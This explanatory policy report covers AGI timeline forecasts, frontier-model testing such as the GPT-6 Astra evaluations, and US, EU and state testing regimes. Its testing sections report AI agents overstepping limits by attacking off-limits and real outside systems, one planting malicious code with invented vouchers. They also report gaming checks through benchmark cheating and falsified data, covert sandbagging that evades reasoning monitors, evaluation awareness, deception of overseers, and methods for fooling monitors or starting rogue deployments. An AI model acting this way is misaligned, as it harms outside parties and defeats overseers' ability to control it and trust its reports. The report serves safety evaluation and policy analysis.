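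Only part of the April change came from new data. Kokotajlo had thought that an Automated Coder would need an 80 per cent time horizon of three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered the requirement to one year. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

Forecasters also tend to revise their dates in the same direction at around the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, which tracks individual predictions, shows that only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier during 2025, whereas everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Those who did so in 2026 were reacting to the same models and charts, so ten forecasters who change their minds in the same month may provide little more evidence than one.

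### Why the medians lie decades apart

Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts forecast that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and that they could take over every occupation by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two milestones should arrive at about the same time. The 69-year gap suggests that the wording of the question affects the answers as much as beliefs about AI do.

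Metaculus users forecast a "weakly general" AI in August 2028, four years before the first general system. 80,000 Hours considers Metaculus's definition of a general system both too hard and too easy to meet. The definition includes robotics, which lags behind other fields, so an AI could do most remote office jobs without meeting it. But it does not require long projects or new scientific insight, so an AI could also meet it without being able to do those jobs. Much of Metaculus's forecasting community also appears to be unusually interested in AI.

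The Forecasting Research Institute's definition also requires AGI to be on sale, to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. An AI system that surpassed humans at AI research but was used only inside one company could transform AI development without meeting any of these requirements.

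The institute's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80 per cent likely. Multiplying the institute's forecasts by that 80 per cent gives a chance of about 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. The chance that AGI has arrived therefore passes 50 per cent in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the institute published separate medians for the two questions.

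The institute also asked panelists when most of them would agree that AGI exists, which may be years after it arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had already needed a correction because of another question that asked panelists to predict the panel's answers.

The AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast makes the political assumption that there will be no deliberate slowdown, but Amodei had called for one in September. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. Nardo (2026) points out in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was much more accurate about technology than about politics. If politics now matters more to the course of AI, forecasts of what will happen should become less precise even as the technical models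 improve.

These forecasts are old. The superforecasters surveyed in 2022 answered before ChatGPT existed, and AI Impacts' researchers answered before the first reasoning models. Even the institute's 2026 survey closed in May, six months before METR's report. Its experts' average forecast for AI's importance to society by 2040 had already risen from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, on a ten-level scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Superforecasters' average had risen by about twice as much.

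**Feedback and bottlenecks.** Forecasters who agree about what AI can do today can still disagree by a decade about when AGI will arrive. Suppose that AGI requires AI software to double in quality ten more times, and that the next doubling takes six months. If AI's help makes each doubling take 20 per cent less time than the one before, all ten take 27 months. If ideas become harder to find or computing power runs short, so that each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the one before, all ten take 13 years. The second doubling would take 4.8 months in the first case and 7.2 in the second, a difference that could easily go undetected within METR's wide interval.

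The medians also make the disagreement look sharper than it is. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from individual experts' uncertainty and the rest from disagreement between them. In August, Lifland's 80 per cent range for an Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### The sceptics' technical case

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that large language models cannot reach human-level intelligence. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quotes him calling them "not a viable path". In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun argued that an intelligent machine needs a world model to predict the results of its actions and plan accordingly. People and animals build such models largely by watching the world and acting in it,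 whereas language models learn mostly from text.

LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate when a model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of making the answer irretrievably wrong, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer is right only 37 per cent of the time.

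The formula is correct, but it assumes that the model cannot recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often notice errors and go back, and a coding agent can run its program, see it fail and try again. Models now complete tasks that take a skilled person many hours, which would be almost impossible if they could not recover from any mistake. The argument still applies where a model gets no reliable signal that it has made an error, as in much of the work that METR's automatic scoring leaves out.

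LeCun's point about world models applies mainly to the broader definitions of AGI. A superhuman AI researcher would work with code and experimental data, and would not need a toddler's understanding of falling objects. He could therefore be right about human-level intelligence while AI companies still automate most of their research. That automated research might then find what language models lack, although his argument gives reason to doubt that language models could find it.

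Other sceptics start from practical results, such as the gap Naam found between benchmarks and real work at OpenAI and Google. Earlier in the year, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated a much smaller gap. It found that models' time horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks, and that the gap did not seem to be growing rapidly.

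Naam has the newer data, and his factor of 33 for OpenAI comes from the company's own records. But if horizons double every four months both on benchmarks and in real work, a factor of three is a delay of about six months and a factor of 33 is a delay of about 20 months. Neither delay would put AGI decades away. The sceptical case therefore depends on AI improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks, and OpenAI's figures do not establish whether it does.

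A Redwood Research author also found evidence that progress is uneven. Models' 50 per cent horizon was around 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. The author had expected it to be about four times as long. This supports forecasts that AGI will arrive soon if AI research consists largely of work that is easy to check, but weakens them if the main limit is judgement.

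Estimates of how much AI helps with research have been erratic. Second Thoughts pointed out that when the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, it found that this help had reached only 17 per cent of the predicted level. In November the group put AI's help five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI's help grew extraordinarily fast in 2026, or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong. Another measurement of the same kind at Anthropic, and one at a rival, would help to settle which.

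### Claims that AGI has already arrived

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived." OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era" and, speaking for himself, said, "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Both also had a commercial interest, since OpenAI sells Astra and Huang's company sells the chips that run such models.

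The society, which has a conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over several decades. There is no generally accepted test, and the candidates measure very different things:

- Alan Turing's imitation game requires a machine to converse like a person. The society cites evidence from earlier GPT models but none from Astra.
- The Wozniak coffee test requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, which a model without a robot body cannot even attempt.
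- Nils Nilsson's employment test requires a machine to do the jobs that people are paid to do.
- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, set ten varied tasks and would accept success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Marcus referred to these tasks in his response to Huang.

Astra's results are impressive but uneven. It needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but only 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, two benchmarks for AI agents. The ARC Prize Foundation cautions that a near-perfect score on its benchmark would not prove that a model was AGI.

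Astra helped to formalise and check OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but a more capable internal model produced the proof. As AGI Society points out, abilities spread across several systems do not show that any one of them is general.

A law that applied once AGI existed would have been unworkable that September. It would already have been in force on Brockman's view but not on Hassabis's definition, and a company could have chosen whichever suited it. Under the coffee test, the law would not have applied even if a model could break into a power grid. Lawmakers can avoid this dispute by specifying the capability that worries them, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human help, and the test result that would show a model has it.

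### A range of dates for planning

A policymaker who needs a range for when AGI in the broad sense will arrive could reasonably use the end of 2027 to about 2050. The early end comes from the AI Futures Project, which gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This estimate deserves some weight because the group has followed the field closely and most broad panels have underestimated progress on benchmarks. But the group's November forecast relies heavily on one company's evidence, which outsiders cannot fully check.

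If we assume that the AI Futures Project gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, and that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts would give it almost no chance, we can average the two forecasts. Giving the AI Futures Project a quarter of the weight yields about 12 per cent, and giving it half yields 25 per cent. Both figures assume no deliberate slowdown.

The late end of the range is less certain, since the institute's median expert sees about a 60 per cent chance that AGI will come after 2050 or not at all. Those experts answered before the latest evidence, which is a reason to trust their late dates less but not to ignore them. If planning requires a single estimate, the early 2030s are defensible. Hassabis's 2030 and Metaculus's 2032 are both close to that, though neither is precise enough to rule out a much earlier or later arrival.

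The range for AI that can automate AI research needs to be earlier, because a company could have such AI internally before any system meets the broader definitions. Most of the AI Futures Project's projections for it fall between February and December 2027. If, at the end of 2027, AI at the leading companies still needs people to choose its experiments and catch its mistakes, policymakers will have good reason to move the start of their range later.

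## What tests of frontier models have caught and missed

A law that names a dangerous capability instead of AGI works only as well as the test for that capability. Testing reduces the danger if it finds what matters and companies then change their plans. The fullest public record on both points concerns GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes tests by the company and several outside groups.

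### The steps of a pre-deployment test

Outside testers need access to a model, and the company that makes it decides how much to give. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. On two of those days it had high-volume access that included the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could not complete some of its tests of how well people can monitor Astra, and warned that it had too little time for a deeper analysis. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations that METR has done since 2023. METR did only three of them without the developer's involvement, all on Chinese models that anyone can download.

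Testers try to get the model's best performance, because a model that underperforms in testing looks safer than it is. On a set of questions about laboratory know-how relevant to biological threats, Astra scored 63 per cent, below the 80 per cent that OpenAI uses as a warning level. But Astra had refused many of the questions, and its score rose to 90 per cent when OpenAI counted every refusal as a right answer, as it does to be cautious. For some tests, developers avoid this problem by using a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Computing power also affects results. AISI found that letting AI agents use more of it changes their measured capability and how fast the best models seem to be improving.

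The capability tasks range from exam questions to attacks on real software. AISI has a suite of 95 short cyber tasks and builds simulated networks for longer attacks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step intrusion into a simulated company network in two of ten attempts.

OpenAI's experts gave Astra the harder task of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised but gave no advice. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to break into the official release. The operating system took up to 12 hours. A demanding test can therefore take days to run, in addition to the work of preparing it. OpenAI recruited 19 scientists for one of its biology tests and 12 for another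 to measure how well people do on them.

Testers also check a model's safeguards by trying jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make the model give help it should refuse. A low failure rate can still be too high if an attacker can keep trying. A safeguard that stops 99 per cent of independent attempts has only about a 37 per cent chance of stopping 100 in a row. In February 2026 AISI reported that an automated technique could produce jailbreaks that worked across many requests, even against the best-defended systems.

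Someone must then compare the results with a threshold. OpenAI's thresholds are in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI rates a model Critical for cyberattack if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. In biology, Astra crossed the warning level on three of the four tests for the lower rating, High, and on none of the four tests for Critical. OpenAI set the levels for its newest biology tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls those levels preliminary.

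Finally, the company decides whether to release the model. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide. Outside testers can only influence the decision.

### Decisions that followed from test results

OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical cyber level. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It had also paused some training for two weeks that summer, in response to a real attack by its agents rather than a test result.

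The evidence on Astra comes from several testers, including two security companies, Gray Swan and Irregular. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published all the figures, but only the first two rows are from its own tests.

| Test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked an off-limits system during very hard cyber tasks | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
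| Refused forbidden cyber requests | OpenAI | 59% | 91.5% |
| Obeyed hidden malicious instructions at least once in 15 attempts | Gray Swan | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Solved challenges in real software and hardware | Irregular | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36 of 100 | 17 of 10,000 |
| 50 per cent time horizon on maths problems, without written reasoning | AISI | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

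Irregular's results confirm a large rise in cyber capability, but they do not fully establish the Critical rating. In Irregular's tests, Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The evidence that Astra can defeat well-protected systems comes mainly from OpenAI's own experts. OpenAI had some reason not to exaggerate, since the rating delayed a product and restricted its sale, but a reputation for power also helps to sell a model. OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards were good enough for release deserves more suspicion, because it allowed the sale.

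In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. This is the clearest case of a test stopping a release. But the tests were internal and the account comes from the press, so outsiders cannot tell how bad the results were or whether OpenAI would have released a slightly better model.

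AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview independently supported the company's warnings about cyberattacks. Digital Watch reports that the model passed 68.6 per cent of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, compared with 48.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 later scored 71.4 per cent. Restricting one company's dangerous model therefore gives defenders extra time only until its rivals catch up.

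OpenAI released Astra despite AISI's most troubling finding about it. AISI simulated difficult cyber tests in which the model appeared to have internet access by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent), Astra attacked outside software projects that were not part of its task. When the instructions made it clearer that the internet was off limits, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The attacks affected nothing outside the simulation. OpenAI published these findings in the system card on the day it released the model.

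AISI also found that Astra made such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In OpenAI's own test, shown in the first row of the table, Astra did far better than its predecessor. The two tests rank the models in opposite orders, though both measure whether a model stays within its task under pressure. OpenAI's test gave Astra two planted targets, while AISI's gave it what looked like the whole internet. A company that had run only OpenAI's test could easily have concluded that it had solved the problem. OpenAI cautions that a zero in its test does not establish that Astra would respect every limit.

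### A rigorous trial that took too long

A randomised trial is the most direct way to find out whether AI helps people do something dangerous. Hong and colleagues ran one in mid-2025 and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks resembling the steps involved in making a virus, and randomly assigned them to work either with AI models or with only the internet. The two groups should otherwise differ only by chance, so a large difference in results could be attributed to the models.

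The trial found no significant benefit from AI. About four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate, which makes it better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one.

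Newer models such as Claude Opus 4.5 had superseded the ones in the trial by the time it came out, so it can't settle whether Astra would help a novice. Astra scored 56 per cent on one set of virology questions, where experts averaged 22, but Hong's trial is a reason to doubt that such scores mean success in a laboratory. Companies can run question sets on every model in time for its release, but not a trial that takes months. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution and says further laboratory studies could change that judgement. A regulator could likewise take precautions based on the quick tests, and use trials on older models to judge how far to trust them.

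### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make it impossible for examiners to learn how the model will behave when nobody is testing it. Apollo Research found signs of this awareness in the chain of thought in 41 per cent of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting and 51 per cent at its maximum setting. The figure for GPT-5.5 at the high setting was 28 per cent. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about how Astra would behave outside the tests.

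Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of real tasks, recognises half of all tests and never misbehaves in the ones it recognises. Testers will measure a rate of 1 per cent. They can recover the correct rate by discarding the runs in which the model mentions being tested, but only if it mentions this every time it recognises a test.

OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the final stage of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff in a simulated workspace. Astra received 53 per cent fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than Sol. The reduction was 57 per cent when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, so Astra's advantage did not come from the cases where it said it was being tested. The simulation was also fairly realistic. Another AI model, asked to pick the real transcript from a pair, wrongly chose the simulated one 43 per cent of the time, compared with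 the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The correction depends on an informative chain of thought, and Astra's is less informative than its predecessor's. It is shorter, more often empty, and easier for the model to control. When AISI asked models to follow rules about how they wrote their reasoning, Astra complied in 93 per cent of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48 per cent.

A model could also do badly on purpose to seem less capable, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do this on questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 85 to 69 per cent, enough to put a model on the safe side of a threshold. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of its deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol. Because OpenAI ordered the deception, the test is evidence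 that Astra can hide sandbagging but doesn't show that it is inclined to. Still, the company concluded that if Astra did try to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's simulations, Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation and sometimes spotted real mistakes in the setup. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nobody can be hurt, the results are much less alarming. AISI could not rule this out, but noted that in earlier incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated before they acted.

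### What follows when testers find nothing

A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but it may miss one if it is too short or too narrow. Apollo, for example, found falsified data at a rate of 17 in 10,000 runs. A tester who did only 100 runs would have had an 84 per cent chance of seeing no case.

Even rare behaviour matters when a model does a lot of work. In OpenAI's simulation, 34 of the 54,218 tasks (0.063 per cent) led to a serious flag. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. OpenAI's examples include using a secret credential without permission and altering a safeguard to finish a job. OpenAI warns that its staff's work differs from the public's, so the rate outside the company could be higher or lower.

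Testing is hardest when it tries to establish what a model will choose to do. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes such tests as "still nascent", because they have to establish whether a model will misbehave, not just whether it can. A model can face an unlimited number of situations, and testers can try only the ones they think of. AISI said its tests of Astra covered a small band of undesired behaviours.

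Scores can also overstate a model's abilities. Astra got full marks on a public benchmark of software attacks, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling another published flaw. OpenAI therefore built a new set from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor. In a biology test that OpenAI has since retired, some versions of the model worked out how many answers were correct from a label left in the software. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. Examiners who rely on automatic scores without reading what the model did can therefore credit it with skills it never used.

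### Tests that reached the outside world

Testing itself caused harm in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them. The agents were running without the safeguards that OpenAI's public products had at the time, which OpenAI believes would have prevented the attack.

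According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI discovered later that month that its own tests had reached real people. It had run a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against outside people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

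AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do at their best. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised by the lack of network restrictions and found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" in those conditions. AISI accepts that its test design helped cause them. A mistake in the instructions had also led some agents to treat the exercise as unsolvable by the intended route. The mistake is only part of the explanation, because other agents went beyond the task even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

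Anthropic had four incidents of its own, all in cyber tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic says its models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* adds a private cybersecurity tester to the list of organizations with such incidents. Outside systems were therefore at risk whether testers had opened the connection deliberately, left it open by mistake or believed they had closed it.

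Testers should limit in advance what an agent can reach, rather than relying on it to stay within the task. They should also check that the task can be solved as intended, because models are more likely to look for another way when a task seems impossible. And they need to monitor the test as it runs. AISI's general security monitoring triggered an alert on 28 July, and staff stopped the tests within an hour, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July.

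Testing a model without internet access is safer, but it may understate how dangerous the model would be in the hands of real attackers, who have that access. AISI plans finer controls that keep some of the realism, and will require testers to justify internet access each time. This safer setup takes more preparation, which is hard to fit into a testing period of a few days.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that, after the incidents, AISI searched about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed. Anthropic's first search of its own records picked out 9.2 million transcripts. Claude examined these more closely and found the four known incidents and no others as serious. AISI's simulation of accidental internet access and OpenAI's test with off-limits targets were both responses to such incidents, created only after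 the behaviour had appeared in the real world.

### Risks before release

None of these models needed a public release to attack an outside system, so the months of internal use need tests of their own.

Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before allowing wider internal use of Mythos Preview as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only after that review, while staff were using the model under monitoring. A day was too short to test the long tasks that concerned the company most. The institute still considers tests before deployment necessary, but argues that control should depend mainly on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass behavioural tests before internal use as coding agents,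 and then restricts their use for a period.

METR has tried assessing companies instead of individual releases. For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that keeps running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the assessment combined benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges with private information on how the companies used, trained and monitored their agents.

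METR concluded that the AI companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small unauthorized operation, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

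One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving AI and managed to disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Since models at the time had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, METR judged that monitoring this reasoning would probably work. It would have been hard to reach this conclusion from a release test, because it depends on the company's defences as well as on the model.

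That judgement was already less secure by September. Astra's time horizon on maths problems without written reasoning was almost nine times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's. In OpenAI's tests, monitors with access to both Astra's actions and its reasoning still caught nearly all the sabotage they were looking for, but the monitors the company uses in practice sometimes failed to treat it as urgent. If this trend continues, OpenAI expects to soon be much less confident of detecting misbehaviour.

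METR warned in May that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months, and it recommends repeating such assessments regularly. Its second round ran from August to October, about six months after the first. In the meantime, OpenAI released a model that it rated Critical for cyberattack.

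## Testing rules in force and proposed

As of early December 2026, no US law requires a company to let the government test a frontier model before release. Federal officials test models under voluntary agreements with developers, and members of Congress have introduced bills that would require testing. The European Union and some US states have binding rules, but these mostly leave testing to developers and require them to disclose what they find.

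If the AI Futures Project is right, a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027, perhaps as early as February. A testing regime would then have only months to start working. It would also have to cover models used only inside a company, because an AI that automates research could do its most important work before any release or without one. Someone would need the power to restrict or delay a model that did badly in testing.

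| Regime | Who tests | Voluntary or mandatory | Days allowed | Date of effect | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies | Voluntary | Up to 30 | Signed 2 June 2026; framework final by 4 August | No power to block release |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | CAISI | Voluntary | No set period | All five leading US developers since May 2026 | Developer decides |
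| White House accord | External auditors | Voluntary | No set period | 29 September 2026 | No legal consequence |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | AISI | Voluntary | Agreed with developer | Since 2023 | Developer decides |
| EU AI Act | Developers; the European Commission can also test | Mandatory | No set period | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Fines; Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
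| California, New York and Illinois laws | Developers; outside auditors in Illinois | Mandatory | No set period | California 1 January 2026; New York 1 January 2027; Illinois passed by June 2026 | Mainly penalties for breaking the rules |
| Hassabis's standards body | New industry-funded body, with federal agencies | Voluntary, later mandatory | Up to 30 | Proposed July 2026 | Eventually, no release in the US |
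| American AI Security Act | NSA | Mandatory | 30, plus a possible 30 | Introduced 10 November 2026 | Release depends on following NSA recommendations |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers and independent auditors | Mandatory | No set period | Introduced 23 July 2026; under revision | Commerce Secretary can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers and registered outside evaluators | Mandatory | No set period | Private draft, November 2026 | Commerce Department can ask a judge to halt the model |

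### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary procedure with the developers. It has four steps:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber capability, and the director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
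2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure improve their defences.

The order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) confirms that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

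The agencies came close to meeting their deadline. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* on 4 August, 63 days after the signing, that the White House had finalised the framework. A government can evidently set up a voluntary procedure in about two months, at least when it already employs people who can do the testing.

Outsiders could not judge how good the procedure was. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed basic open questions, including how the review would work and which models counted as frontier. On 10 September, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework's text.

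The day before, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations had written to Trump asking him to release the framework. The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued that a framework known only to the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. Small companies would struggle to prepare for a review without seeing its standards.

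Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that participation could be close to mandatory, because companies that refuse risk national security scrutiny and damage to their reputations. The government had already frozen Anthropic's strongest models in June. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) counts this as one of two cases of improvised regulation that summer, with the other involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in Tom's Hardware that officials could use their say over early access against companies in conflict with the administration. His worry is reasonable, since Anthropic was then suing the Defense Department for labelling it a supply chain risk.

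The procedure is in place early enough even if the short forecasts are right, but its benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could automate AI research without qualifying for review. The review also applies only to models that a company plans to share, which excludes those kept for internal research.

### Other voluntary testing

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that all five companies now give CAISI access to models before release. When it signed the new agreements, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models.

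CAISI's position is less secure than that record suggests. It was founded in 2023 under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, was renamed by the Trump administration in 2025, and has no permanent basis in law. In spring 2026 its new director, the former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic. Such concerns will keep arising, because most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for one of a handful of companies.

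The UK's AISI also depends on the companies' consent. It can't demand access to a model or delay a launch, and it left some of its work on GPT-6 Astra unfinished because the testing period was short. But both institutes are already running, which matters most if AGI is close, because a government could give either one legal powers faster than it could recruit a new staff.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the voluntary accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor could look at internal use as well as releases, which would make the accord broader than the June order. But no law requires a company to keep its promise or act on an auditor's findings.

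Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

### Laws in Europe and the US states

The EU AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers of any regime in force. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can test a model itself, fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order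 it to restrict or withdraw the model.

A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before release, so the Commission may learn of a problem only after people are using the model. The Act also applies mainly to models on the European market and largely excludes models used only for a company's internal processes. A research model kept in a Californian data centre would probably not be covered.

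California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in effect since 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. They must also send California summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act, which also centres on safety plans and incident reports, takes effect on 1 January 2027. WXXI News reports that developers must register from November 2026.

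Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Virginia has passed a law on independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check developers' work, but the law only requires state officials to study whether the idea is feasible.

Some of these laws took much longer to start than others. California's took effect about three months after the governor signed it. The EU's entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until two years later. A law that requires companies to publish documents can start quickly because the companies do the work, while a regulator that has to examine the models needs staff and tests first.

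The state laws will be in place even if AI starts to automate research in early 2027. They could give officials a warning, particularly through California's summaries on internal use. But that warning would depend on the developer's own assessment, and METR found that Anthropic's public report had understated how much its research was speeding up.

### The standards body that Hassabis proposed

Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices US stockbrokers. Brokerage firms pay for FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. AI companies would similarly provide most of the money for the new body, enough to hire leading experts and buy computing power for large-scale tests. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

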